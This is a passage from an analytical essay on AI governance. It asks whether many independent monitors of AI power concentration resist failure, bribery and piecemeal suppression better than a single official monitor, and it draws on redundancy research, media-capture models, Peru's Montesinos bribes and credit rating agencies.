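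Harré comes closer to the dispute about monitors, arguing that overlapping jurisdictions can try out different rules and that spreading veto points among many bodies makes them harder to manipulate. The paper doesn't test this claim about resistance to capture. Its formal model describes how rules spread among firms according to their benefits and costs, and has no term for capture. Its case studies don't compare how often centralised and polycentric bodies were captured, and one of them, the internet's domain-name coordinator ICANN, is a single organisation with many constituencies. Harré leaves the measurements needed for such a comparison to future work. The argument also relies on vetoes, which monitors don't have. For monitors, it would have to rest on the difficulty of influencing several publishers instead of one, which is a separate question.

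*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates the resilience of six existing arrangements by their redundancy, diversity and lack of a single point of failure. It rates American oversight of sentencing algorithms as adequate because states choose their own tools and no one failure would affect them all, though nobody monitors the tools across states. The EU's AI Act is also rated adequate. It has an AI Office, three other central bodies and at least 27 national authorities, but 14 of the 27 member states had designated no authority by the relevant deadline, so Rost describes the Act's resilience as designed but not yet demonstrated. Britain's AI Security Institute rates lower because nothing would replace it if it lost political support, though others could keep using the testing software it has released. These ratings are one analyst's judgments about AI governance in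 general. Nobody appears to have tested whether several monitors of AI power would be more reliable than one.

### How much reliability extra monitors add

Simple arithmetic shows why redundancy is attractive and where its benefits stop. Suppose each monitor has a probability of 0.2 of failing to report a dangerous increase in someone's power, whether because it has closed, lacks data or makes a mistake. Suppose also that the failures are independent, meaning that one monitor's failure makes another's no more likely. The probability that all *n* monitors fail is then 0.2 multiplied by itself *n* times:

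*P(all fail) = 0.2ⁿ*

With four mediocre monitors this is 0.0016, or about one in 600, which a single monitor would have to be extremely good to match.

The picture changes if the monitors have a weakness in common. A common-cause failure is one event, such as a new law or the loss of a shared data source, that disables several monitors at once. If a tenth of each monitor's failure risk comes from such a cause, the 0.2 divides into a shared risk of 0.02 and a separate risk of 0.18, and the result is approximately:

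*P(all fail) ≈ 0.02 + 0.18ⁿ*

| Number of monitors | No shared risk | A tenth of the risk is shared | A twentieth of the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.052 | 0.046 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 8 | 0.000003 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

If the monitors share a tenth of their risk of failure, going from four monitors to eight lowers the probability that all of them fail by about 0.001. Keeping four monitors and halving the shared risk lowers it by about 0.01. These probabilities are invented, but the pattern holds for any shared risk, because adding monitors can never lower the probability of total failure below the shared risk. Once there are a few monitors, making them more different from one another helps more than adding to their number.

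Engineers have learned from accidents that redundant parts can fail together. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a Boeing 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982 after flying through volcanic ash. The industry had considered the loss of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 shut down when its software produced a number that was too large. Control passed to an identical backup, which did the same a few milliseconds later.

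The usual remedy is to build the backup differently. Downer reports experiments in which diverse designs were safer than identical ones, though less safe than fully independent designs would have been. One reason is that different designs tend to fail under the same difficult conditions. This applies to monitors too. A secret military data centre, for example, would be hard to find for every monitor that relies on public data. Suppose nine in ten dangerous developments are fairly visible and each monitor misses 12% of them, while the tenth is well hidden and each monitor misses it 92% of the time. Each monitor's overall failure rate is still 20%, but about 7% of developments escape all four, rather than the 0.16% expected if their failures were independent, even if nothing disables the monitors together.

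### What AI monitors have in common

Today's AI monitors share several things that could make them fail together, including funding. Epoch AI has received much of its money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also supports many other groups that study AI. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, several monitors might have to cut back in the same year.

Monitors can also share a legal jurisdiction. Epoch AI, METR and Stanford's AI Index are all American, so a single federal law on publishing AI data, or a change in the tax treatment of nonprofits and universities, could affect all three. A monitor in Europe or Asia would be less exposed to such changes, but would have more trouble getting information from American companies.

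Monitors also share data. Stanford's AI Index takes figures on notable AI models from Epoch AI, so the same number appearing in both counts as only one piece of evidence. Epoch AI depends on what Nvidia tells investors about its largest customers. If Nvidia stopped disclosing this, every estimate that used it would get worse.

Finally, monitors may depend on technology from the companies they watch. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, provide much of the world's cloud storage and office software. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court itself. Monitors that use the same language model to read company filings could also make the same mistakes.

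Setting up more organisations would not remove these dependencies. A better approach is for each system to work from different inputs, which Downer calls functional diversity. Navy navigators, for example, check a satellite position against the ship's bearing to known landmarks. One AI monitor could estimate compute from chip sales, another from satellite images and building permits, and another from electricity contracts. These methods would still share some weaknesses. A company that rented small amounts of compute in many places through intermediaries might escape detection by all three.

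### Sagan's objections

The best-known argument against redundancy comes from the political scientist Scott Sagan. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American nuclear sites hired more guards, and Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. He thought extra guards could introduce common-mode errors, in which a single cause makes several safeguards fail, encourage shirking, and lead managers to take more risks.

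Adding a part to a system can cause a common-mode error, a fault that disables all the parts. For example, an extra guard might be secretly working with terrorists. Downer gives a similar example with aircraft engines. Suppose each engine fails on one flight in ten, one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane, and the plane can fly on a single engine. Four engines are much less likely than two to fail all at once, but more likely to include one that explodes. The total probability of disaster is about 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four.

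One AI monitor can also damage the others. If a company gave confidential data to several nonprofits and one leaked it, the company might cut off all of them. A false accusation by one could also make the public doubt the rest. But a corrupt monitor usually can't stop an honest one from publishing, whereas a corrupt guard can let attackers in. Sagan's first objection is therefore stronger against monitors that depend on access companies grant voluntarily than against those that use public data.

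Adding monitors also raises the risk of false alarms. *The Robust Federation* (2008), a study of the safeguards that hold federal states together, argues that adding safeguards would be enough if the only danger were that they might fail to react. If four monitors each had a 0.05 probability of raising a false alarm in a given year, and their errors were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be about 0.19. Legislators could reduce this to about 0.014 by acting only when at least two monitors agreed, but the probability of a missed warning would rise to about 0.027. Both probabilities would still be lower than with a single monitor, which would have a 0.05 probability of a false alarm and a 0.2 probability of a missed warning. However, legislators would now need the monitors to examine the same question in time to act on it.

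Shirking occurs when people do less because they expect somebody else to do the work. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective and each extra guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so the combined force peaks at about 84% with two guards and achieves nothing with six. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, shows that this result depends heavily on how the loss is modelled. If each extra guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the combined force improves until it has five guards, when it is about 92% effective, and then declines slowly. Bunn considers this version more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, but notes that no public data could settle the matter.

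Bunn adds that a larger force can make each guard more effective. Guards who expect to be outgunned may run away, and a site with enough staff can require two people to be present for any critical task, so that each checks the other. Monitors could similarly check each other by reproducing one another's estimates. They also compete for attention and funding, which gives them a reason to find things first, though perhaps not to do dull work such as tracing small chip purchases. Bunn wanted to settle the question with mock attacks on nuclear sites. An equivalent for AI would be to ask several monitors to estimate a cooperating company's compute and then compare their answers with the company's records.

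Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a guarded site to see which of Sagan's effects could make it less secure. Common-mode error did, because the site hired more guards than its managers could supervise, which made it easier for terrorists to infiltrate the force. Shirking made the infiltration problem worse, but alone it wasted effort without reducing security. That result depends partly on the assumption that a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55%, however many colleagues the guard has. Security recovered when the simulated managers increased supervision along with the number of guards. The nearest equivalent for AI monitors would be to require each new one to publish its methods and funding.

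Sagan's remaining objection is that extra protection encourages extra risk, an effect he called overcompensation. Legislators who saw a dozen organisations monitoring AI companies might feel less need to give any of the monitors legal powers, and the companies could cite those organisations as proof that somebody was checking. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, managers who felt secure opened more risky facilities until their guards could barely cope. This left the site with no spare capacity to cope with infiltration, though it did not by itself reduce security.

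Two other criticisms are harder for advocates of redundancy to answer. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, considered redundancy largely irrelevant to nuclear security. According to Ghaffarzadegan, one of his doubts was whether an extra guard counts as redundant at all, since one guard may not be able to do the task alone. The same doubt applies to today's AI monitors, most of which cannot replace one another.

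Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objects that earlier theories ignored how agencies react to each other. In his model, using several agencies can help a government whose aims they don't share. It helps less if even one of them already shares those aims, and several can do worse than one if they leave the work to each other. Applied to monitors, this means the public gains most from having several when it cannot be sure that any particular one shares its aims. That is a reasonable description of AI power, where monitors have to watch both governments and companies.

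### Two cases of survival

Nobody has yet closed an official monitor of AI power, but governments have ended other kinds of official monitoring, and in at least two recent cases the work continued elsewhere. One case was the panel of experts that the United Nations Security Council set up in 2009 to report on violations of its sanctions against North Korea. By 2024 the panel had eight members, including a Russian and a Chinese expert, and was looking into reports that Russia was obtaining North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel stopped work at the end of April, although the sanctions remained in force.

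In October 2024 eleven states announced a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. The members are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia and found that North Korea had sent at least 100 ballistic missiles to Russia in 2024, along with millions of rounds of ammunition. A second report, in October 2025, covered cybercrime and estimated that North Korea had stolen at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency since the start of 2024.

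The team still has its members' intelligence, which was an important source for the panel, and Russia can no longer block the team or press it to change its text. But the team lacks the authority of the United Nations. The Security Council had urged every state to cooperate with the panel, whereas countries outside the eleven have no comparable duty to answer the team's questions, even if North Korean ships use their ports. Governments also find it easier to dismiss a report by the United States and its partners than one that a Russian and a Chinese expert helped to write. More than a year passed between the end of the panel and the team's first report, while the arms trade that both wanted to document continued.

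The other case began in May 2025, when the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) announced that it would stop updating its database of costly weather and climate disasters. NOAA cited changing priorities, its legal mandates and staffing. The database listed 403 disasters between 1980 and 2024 that each cost the country at least $1 billion after adjusting for inflation, and more than $2.9 trillion in total. Adam Smith, the scientist who had led the work, moved to Climate Central, a nonprofit research group, which relaunched the database in October 2025. The first update counted 14 disasters in the first half of 2025, at a cost of about $101 billion.

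In this case the successor preserved most of the substance. It had the archive, the method and the person who knew the method best, so the new figures are comparable with the old ones. But the database lost the official status that had made it easy for federal agencies and legislators to cite, and it now depends on Climate Central's ability to raise money. It still relies partly on federal records, such as flood and crop insurance claims, so the government could still weaken it. The revived database is also not an independent check on the original. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. criticised NOAA's version in 2024 because outsiders could not trace many of its loss estimates to their sources, and a successor that uses the same methods may have the same errors.

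Closed monitors that nobody replaced attract much less attention, so these cases don't show that monitoring usually survives. Neither case is an example of redundancy in the strict sense, because the successors started only after the official bodies had stopped. Both depended on outsiders who already had much of the necessary data or knew where to get it. An official AI monitor that could compel companies to hand over data would be harder to replace, because a nonprofit could copy its published figures and hire its staff but could not order Google to provide next year's chip records.

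## Whether more monitors are harder to capture

Closing a monitor attracts attention, as Russia's veto and the end of NOAA's disaster database did, so someone who wants to hide a growing concentration of power may prefer to leave the monitors open and pay them to keep quiet. Supporters of a polycentric network argue that this becomes too expensive once there are enough monitors. Economists have studied the argument mainly for newspapers and television, and have found that it holds under some conditions, but that under others extra outlets make silence cheaper to buy.

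### What it costs to silence everyone

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2005) models how governments control the news in countries without censorship. The politician in office is either good or bad, and voters can't tell which before the next election. If the politician is bad, media outlets may obtain proof. The politician then sees what the outlets have and privately offers each one a payment to suppress it. Each outlet accepts or refuses, and voters remove the politician only if they see the proof.

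The outcome depends on four quantities. The politician gains *r* from staying in office, and there are *n* outlets. Publishing the story attracts an extra audience worth *a*, which the outlets that publish it share equally. It costs the politician τ (tau) dollars to give an outlet one dollar's worth of benefit. If τ is 1, the politician can hand over cash without loss. τ might be 2 if the law forbids direct payments and the politician has to arrange a favourable regulation for the owner's other businesses instead.

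It might seem that the politician only has to replace the income each outlet would lose. If all of them would otherwise publish, that is *a/n* each, so the total would be the same however many outlets there were. But suppose every other outlet has agreed to stay silent. The remaining one could have the story to itself and earn the whole of *a*, so it will refuse anything less. Every outlet is in this position, because a single report is enough to lose the election. The politician must therefore pay each of them as if it alone would break the story, at a cost of τ*a* each, and will do so only if the total is less than the office is worth. Capture happens when:

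*n < r/(τa)*

Suppose *r* is 100 and *a* is 30. If τ is 1, the politician can buy three outlets for 90 and still gain. Four would cost 120, which is more than *r*, so the politician pays nobody and the story is published. If τ is 2, one outlet costs 60 and two cost 120, so two are enough to keep the outlets independent. Doubling the cost of making payments protects the outlets as much as doubling their number. Besley and Prat expect τ to be lowest for state-owned media and highest for private outlets with many shareholders, since it is hard to do a favour for thousands of people with different interests.

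In the model, new outlets can also enter the market. If entry is cheap enough, there are soon too many outlets to silence. Higher entry costs reduce the number that enter, and those that do can expect to be paid for suppressing what they find.

Comparisons between countries loosely fit the model. Besley and Prat looked at 88 countries and called newspaper ownership concentrated if the five largest papers had more than 75% of the market. In those countries the president or prime minister had been in office for an average of 10.8 years, compared with 5.3 years elsewhere. Corruption was also worse, at 3.5 rather than 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 6. But a ruler who stays in power long may close or buy up newspapers, so long tenure could be the cause of concentrated ownership rather than the result. Besley and Prat also call this evidence crude.

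### How well the assumptions fit AI monitors

In the case of AI power, the model's politician becomes a company or government that wants to hide how powerful it has become, and the outlets become monitors. Then *r* is what the company or government would lose if a monitor published the finding, for example through a competition case.

Besley and Prat assume that one report informs everyone. That is fairly realistic for the legislators, officials and journalists who follow AI policy closely, because they would probably notice a well-supported report from any established monitor. It is less realistic for the general public, most of whom have never heard of Epoch AI or METR.

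They also assume that all outlets hold the same evidence. This is roughly true of public data, because anybody can read what Nvidia tells its investors. It is false for information from inside a company, so *n* should count only the monitors that could reveal a particular fact. If METR learns something from Anthropic's internal tools that no other outsider can see, then *n* is 1 for that story, even if twenty organisations monitor AI.

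Another assumption is that outlets can't fabricate news. They can only publish proof or withhold it, so the only reason to pay them is to keep them silent. This would nearly hold for a count of chips taken from a company's own records, but not for an index of power, because its results depend on how somebody weights the components. With an index, a company might find it cheaper to fund a shadow monitor that publishes favourable findings than to silence the critical monitors.

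The model's assumption that fits AI monitors worst is that they earn money by exposing wrongdoing. A newspaper with a scandal sells more copies, but Epoch AI and METR give their reports away. If *a* were zero, buying a monitor's silence would cost nothing, and no number of monitors would prevent capture. In practice, people who work for nonprofits care about their mission, their reputation and their next grant, so it makes more sense to treat *a* as whatever it would take to keep a monitor quiet. Some monitors would refuse any sum, and in the model one of those is enough to prevent capture. Others might give in fairly easily, especially if they can't pay next year's salaries.

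A company may also have far more money at stake than a monitor does. Suppose a finding would cost a company $1 billion and $10 million would silence a monitor. If τ were 1, it would take 100 monitors to make silencing them all cost as much as the finding, and nobody is likely to fund that many. If τ were 10, ten monitors would be enough. Legislators or donors could raise τ by barring monitors from taking money, free computing or consultancy work from the companies they watch, and by requiring them to publish their funders' names. That would almost certainly cost less than setting up 90 more monitors.

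Suppose foundations have $40 million a year for this work, and silencing a monitor costs about as much as its annual budget. Silencing every monitor would then cost about $40 million, whether the foundations give $10 million each to four monitors or $1 million each to forty. Dividing the same money among more monitors therefore doesn't make capture more expensive, but money from a new source would.

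The model has a single politician, but AI companies are rivals and may gain by exposing each other, which helps the monitors. OpenAI's leaked memo about Anthropic's computing capacity is an example. Rivalry helps less when the companies want to hide the same thing. The five largest owners of compute might all prefer that nobody publish their combined share, and they could split the cost of keeping the monitors silent.

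A long period without warnings would not show whether anyone had captured the monitors. Besley and Prat show that scandals can be rare both where the media are very independent, because politicians behave better, and where the media are completely compliant.

### The best-informed monitors and the price of access

In the basic model, every outlet is equally good at finding proof. Besley and Prat also consider outlets that choose how much to spend on investigating, where those that spend more find everything the others find and more. If the politician can afford to bribe three outlets to stay silent, voters learn the truth only when a fourth also has the proof, so only the three outlets that spend the most on investigating ever take bribes.

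The gap this creates can be large. Each of the three leading outlets stands to gain 30 from finding proof, either as a bribe or as audience income. The fourth would share the audience with the other three, so it stands to gain only 7.5 and spends less on investigating. If the marginal cost of investigating rises in proportion to the chance of success, and the leading outlets find proof in 75% of cases, the fourth finds it in about 19%. The public then learns the truth in about 19% of cases, although somebody knows it in 75%.

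For AI, the obvious targets for capture are the few monitors with access to company data. In this version of the model, a donor would do nothing for the public by giving more money to the best-informed monitor, but would directly raise the chance of exposure by helping the fourth-best monitor see more. That is a reason to improve monitoring from public data even when a better-informed monitor already covers the same company.

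Besley and Prat also describe a politician who can't pay outlets but can grant interviews, and who grants them only to outlets that have kept quiet about bad news. The more outlets get an interview, the less it is worth to each. Suppose interviews are worth 100 in total and the outlets share this equally. With three outlets, each gets about 33, which is more than the 30 from breaking the story, so all three stay silent. With four, each would get only 25, so they prefer to publish. The politician gives up nothing by granting interviews in this version, so *r* no longer matters and even minor embarrassments are worth hiding.

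AI companies already have something similar to offer, because evaluators such as METR depend on access to their models and could lose it by being too critical. But adding monitors helps less here. An interview loses much of its value when every channel has one, whereas METR can still carry out its own tests if Apollo Research tests the same model. More competition would reduce the prestige of being a company's only evaluator, but access is valuable mostly because evaluators need it to do their work, and each could depend on it as heavily if there were twenty of them as if there were two.

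So far, dependence on access has not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic in public. This is encouraging, but outsiders can't tell how many criticisms evaluators softened or left out. A legal right of access would remove this pressure. In this respect, a single official monitor with that right could be harder to capture than many evaluators who rely on permission. Monitors that use only public data also avoid this pressure, but they see less.

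### When more outlets make silence cheaper

*The Price of Silence* (Trombetta and Rossignoli, 2020) changes two features of the model and finds that more outlets can help a bad politician. In this version, only some voters look for political news. The rest choose one outlet for other reasons, such as its sports pages, and hear about a scandal only if that outlet reports it. Profits also rise faster than readership, so small outlets earn less per reader than large ones.

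If fewer than half of voters look for political news, the politician may not have to silence every outlet, because keeping half of the voters uninformed is enough. In Trombetta and Rossignoli's main example, 40% of voters look for political news. With five outlets, one honest report would reach that 40% plus a fifth of the other voters, or 52% in total, so the politician has to buy all five. With six outlets, one report would reach exactly 50%. The model gives ties to the incumbent, so the politician can leave one outlet free.

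That free outlet makes the others much cheaper. An outlet that turned down its bribe would no longer have the interested readers to itself, because it would share them with the free one. Their formula gives the following costs if the office is worth 1 to the politician:

| Outlets | Outlets to silence | Cost of each | Total cost | Capture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.96 | Yes |
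| 4 | 4 | 0.28 | 1.12 | No |
| 5 | 5 | 0.26 | 1.28 | No |
| 6 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 12 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.31 | Yes |
| 100 | 84 | 0.001 | 0.07 | Yes |

In this example the media are free only when there are four or five outlets.

The result reverses only with both changes. If at least half of voters look for political news, the politician must again silence every outlet, and Besley and Prat's result holds. If profits rise more slowly than readership, the total cost of silencing outlets eventually grows without limit as their number increases. Loyal audiences can weaken the protection without reversing it. Besley and Prat calculate the effect of readers who never switch outlets. If half of readers never switch, silencing four outlets in the earlier example costs 75 instead of 120, and keeping the media independent takes six outlets rather than four.

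The direct evidence for a reversal is thin. Trombetta and Rossignoli cite Julia Cagé's research on French local newspapers, in which a new competitor reduced existing papers' circulation by nearly 20% and their revenue by around 40%. This supports the claim that competition makes outlets poorer. They also cite a study of Italian towns by Drago, Nannicini and Sobbrio, in which incumbent mayors were more likely to win re-election after a new local paper appeared. Papers that were easy to buy could explain this result, but so could mayors doing a better job when more journalists were watching.

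Which model suits AI monitors depends on whom their findings have to reach. If a competition authority can act on a report without public pressure, one honest monitor may be enough, and having more monitors makes it more expensive for a company to buy silence. If action requires public pressure, the company may be able to ignore a small nonprofit as long as the organisations journalists usually quote stay quiet. In an extension with outlets of different sizes, Trombetta and Rossignoli find that buying many small outlets is cheaper than buying a few large ones with the same reach. Their theory therefore implies that a handful of well-funded monitors would be harder to capture than dozens of poor ones.

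### What Montesinos paid

Peru has rare records of how much it cost to buy people's silence. Vladimiro Montesinos ran the secret police under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s and bribed politicians, judges and media owners. He made many of them sign receipts and secretly filmed the meetings. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000.

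Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's intelligence chief, bribed a majority in Congress for less than $300,000 a month. Judges cost him about $250,000 a month, though McMillan and Zoido had to guess part of that figure. The television channels cost more than $3 million a month. The most popular channel alone received $1.5 million a month, while most of the politicians got between $5,000 and $20,000 each.

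McMillan and Zoido explain the difference partly by bargaining power. Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, so it needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos bought 17 of the 69 opposition members, and none of them was indispensable because he could have chosen others. In the Supreme Court he needed three of the five judges. But any widely watched television channel could expose him, so he had to buy them all, and each could demand a high price. Besley and Prat's formula rests on the same reasoning, but the prices do not prove it, because television owners were also richer than judges and could reach far more people.

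If an official monitor has a board of nine that decides by majority vote what to publish, a company needs to win over only five members, and no particular member is essential if others are also for sale. Separate monitors are more like the television channels, because each can publish without anyone's agreement. An official monitor could gain some of the same protection by giving every board member the right to publish a dissent and the evidence for it.

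Having several channels was not enough to protect Peruvian television from capture. Six of the seven privately owned channels took Montesinos's money or favours. The exception was Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of viewers. It belonged to *El Comercio*, a financially sound newspaper that one family had controlled since 1898. The owners may have valued their reputation too highly to sell, or Montesinos, who was dismissive of newspapers with small print runs, may have thought the channel too small to matter.

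For a while he seemed to be right. When an opposition candidate for president held a press conference, only Channel N showed it, and Montesinos remarked that the press conference had never existed. Then, in September 2000, the channel repeatedly broadcast a stolen tape of him paying a congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Despite his threats, the other channels began to show it too, and the government soon collapsed.

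The press conference supports Trombetta and Rossignoli, since a report on a minor channel changed nothing. But one free outlet was enough to bring down the government with the tape, which supports Besley and Prat. The quality of the evidence probably made the difference. Viewers could see the money changing hands, and Kouri's claim that it was a personal loan only drew more attention to it. A small AI monitor might have the same effect if it obtained a company's own records, but an estimate that the company could dispute would be much easier to ignore.

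Money also seems to have mattered more than the number of channels. The bribed channels were heavily in debt, and Montesinos persuaded a bank to refinance the debts of two of them. He also had alternatives to bribery. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, said he had turned down $19 million for control of its news. The government took away his citizenship, and with it his right to own the channel. The other owners therefore knew what might happen to them if they refused, which must have reduced the bribes they could demand.

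### Dividing the evidence between official bodies

Overlap can also exist within government. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) showed that splitting regulatory tasks and the means of monitoring among several self-interested regulators can limit capture. A regulator that knows everything about a firm knows exactly how much the firm would gain from the regulator's silence. A regulator that knows only half can't be sure, so it has to ask for a smaller payment if it wants every firm to accept. The government can then outbid the firm with a smaller reward for honest reports.

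The result holds only if the regulators propose the corrupt deal and offer terms that the firm would accept whatever its hidden characteristics. Under those conditions, it holds for different assumptions about what the firm wants and the order in which everyone moves. But an AI company might well make the offer itself, and it would know exactly what it was trying to hide. The model is therefore only weak support for dividing an official AI monitor.

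Dividing the work between monitors would also sacrifice redundancy. A government could let one body inspect chip records and another inspect the contracts between cloud companies and AI developers, so that bribing one wouldn't hide all the evidence. But if either body closed, nobody would see its half. In *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (1999), two regulators also produce a less efficient outcome than one, though the firm profits less from its private information. Two regulators have an advantage when regulators can't commit to a policy, because two are harder to persuade to reopen a settled deal.

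American competition policy is an example of official overlap. The Federal Trade Commission has shared much of its work with the Justice Department since it was created in 1914. The official reason was that the department had too much to do, but Aubert and Laffont (2000) point out in *Multiregulation in developing countries* that Congress could have solved that by adding a bureau to the department. They suggest that Congress also wanted more control over enforcement after a controversial Supreme Court decision on Standard Oil, and that competition between the two agencies limited the discretion of both.

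A company can also get around both agencies without capturing either, by persuading Congress to change the rules they enforce. In 1913 the telephone company AT&T settled a dispute with the Justice Department by promising, among other things, to connect its rivals to its network. In 1921, after heavy lobbying by AT&T, Congress exempted the company's purchases of other telephone companies from the antitrust laws. An official AI monitor would be vulnerable to the same tactic if its right to see data depended on a law that companies could get amended.

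### What happened when a third credit rater grew

Like AI monitors, credit rating agencies assess powerful organisations and publish the results. For decades Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the industry, and many policymakers expected more competition to improve ratings. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) tested this by studying the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the typical industry Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others.

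Where Fitch gained more market share, the older agencies' ratings got worse. They moved closer to the top grade, matched bond yields less closely and predicted default less accurately. In one calculation, firms that Standard & Poor's considered risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it considered safe when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

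In Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation, the companies issuing bonds pay for the ratings and want high ones. An agency resists because a reputation for accuracy brings it business in later years. Competition reduces those future profits, so the agency has less reason to disappoint today's customer. Investors do not always oppose inflated ratings. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* notes that they dislike downgrades of bonds they already own.

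Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) later disputed this finding in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*. They also used Fitch's market share, but found no relation with the level of ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had also adjusted for industry, so the disagreement is about whether their adjustments were sufficient. Evidence on government debt is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers 2000 to 2016 and finds that the two older agencies gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. It also finds that pressure from regulators weakened the temptation to inflate ratings.

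Competition has had better results in related fields. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which the ratings of insurance companies became more informative when a second agency entered the market, and evidence that competition improved the work of analysts who forecast company earnings. Those analysts get their income indirectly from investors rather than from the firms they study, and their forecasts prove right or wrong within months. A bond may have ten or twenty years to run, so it can take much longer to be sure that a lenient rating was wrong.

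These cases suggest that the effect of adding monitors depends on who pays them and who can replace them. Rating agencies originally charged investors but switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. An AI monitor that publishes its findings for everyone also has difficulty charging its readers. If foundations or taxpayers fund it, it doesn't need AI companies as customers. If it depends on AI companies, as the World Bank depended on some of the countries in its Doing Business ranking, it will be under pressure to please those companies.

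Evaluators who need a company's invitation are in a similar position even if they take no money. A company choosing among five evaluators can leave out the one that was harshest last time, and all five know it. Adding a sixth gives the company more choice. Judgments about power may also take years to prove right or wrong, so a lenient evaluator would risk little damage to its reputation in the meantime.

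AI monitors could copy one practice from the rating agencies. Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate almost every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so a company can't escape a bad rating by refusing to buy it. Epoch AI does something comparable when it estimates the compute of companies that have disclosed little. But the agencies can rate an unwilling company only because it has to publish its accounts. They had no such data for the complex mortgage securities of the 2000s, so issuers could avoid a rating by withholding information. Like a bond issuer's accounts, AI companies' total capital spending is public, but how they divide their compute is not, so monitors could not apply the practice to it.

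## Whether authorities can suppress monitors one at a time

An authority that can't afford to bribe every monitor may try threats instead, as Peru's government did with Baruch Ivcher. Threatening them all at once would give them all the same reason to fight back. If the authority attacks one at a time, each attack looks small, and the monitors it hasn't reached can hope it will stop first.

### Why the others may stay quiet

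Suppose four monitors remain that the authority has not yet attacked. If at least three of them protest together, for example by jointly publishing the findings that the authority wants to hide, the campaign becomes too embarrassing to continue. If fewer protest, the authority goes on to attack all four. Protesting costs a monitor 1, in legal fees or lost access, and an attack costs it 4. Each monitor's total cost then depends on how many of the other three protest:

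| Others who protest | Cost of protesting | Cost of staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

In one stable outcome, exactly three monitors protest. Each loses 1, but would lose 4 if it dropped out, because the protest would then fail. The fourth monitor loses nothing and has no reason to join. In another stable outcome, nobody protests. Each monitor loses 4, but would lose 5 if it protested alone. The group loses 16 in total when nobody protests and 3 when three monitors do, but no monitor can move the group from silence to protest by itself.

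Which outcome occurs depends on what the monitors expect of each other. A monitor's protest matters only if exactly two of the other three also protest, in which case it prevents an attack that would cost 4. If each of the others protests with probability *p*, independently, then protesting is worthwhile when:

*4 × 3p²(1 − p) > 1*

This holds when *p* is between about 0.36 and 0.90. A monitor stays silent if it thinks the others are too timid for the protest to succeed, or if it is so confident in them that it expects the protest to succeed without it.

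Attacking one monitor at a time weakens the case for protest further. Suppose the authority will attack only one of the four monitors, chosen at random. A silent monitor then has a one in four chance of losing 4, so its expected loss is 1, the same as the loss from protesting. Even a monitor whose support would make the protest succeed gains nothing by joining. After the attack, three monitors are left, and if the authority attacks again in the same way, the expected loss from silence rises to 1.33. Protest is now worthwhile, but only if all three take part. If one holds back, the next attack leaves two monitors, which are too few to stop the authority. The monitors therefore have the least reason to protest at the start, when a protest could most easily succeed.

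In *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004), Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier describe a ruler who also offers rewards for staying quiet. Two groups of producers could remove a thieving ruler if they acted together. The ruler threatens to tax heavily whichever group proposes this and to give the proceeds to the other group if it refuses. Neither group dares to propose it, so the ruler robs both and never has to pay the reward. The strategy works better for rulers with oil revenue or foreign aid, and against groups that care little about the future. The model is about dictators and taxpayers, but a company could do something similar by offering to transfer a critical evaluator's access to a milder one. An outsider might see no punishment or reward and conclude that the monitors had found little to criticise.

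Monitors can change their incentives by making a pledge before anyone attacks them. Suppose all four agree to protest, but only if all four sign. Signing then never leaves a monitor worse off than refusing. If the other three have signed, its signature saves it from an attack, and if they haven't, the pledge has no effect and no monitor protests in vain. Because the pledge needs every signature, no monitor can leave the protest to the others, but any monitor can block it by refusing to sign, so the authority would need to capture only one. Requiring three signatures removes that veto but again lets one monitor leave the protest to the others.

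### Argentina takes over its price index

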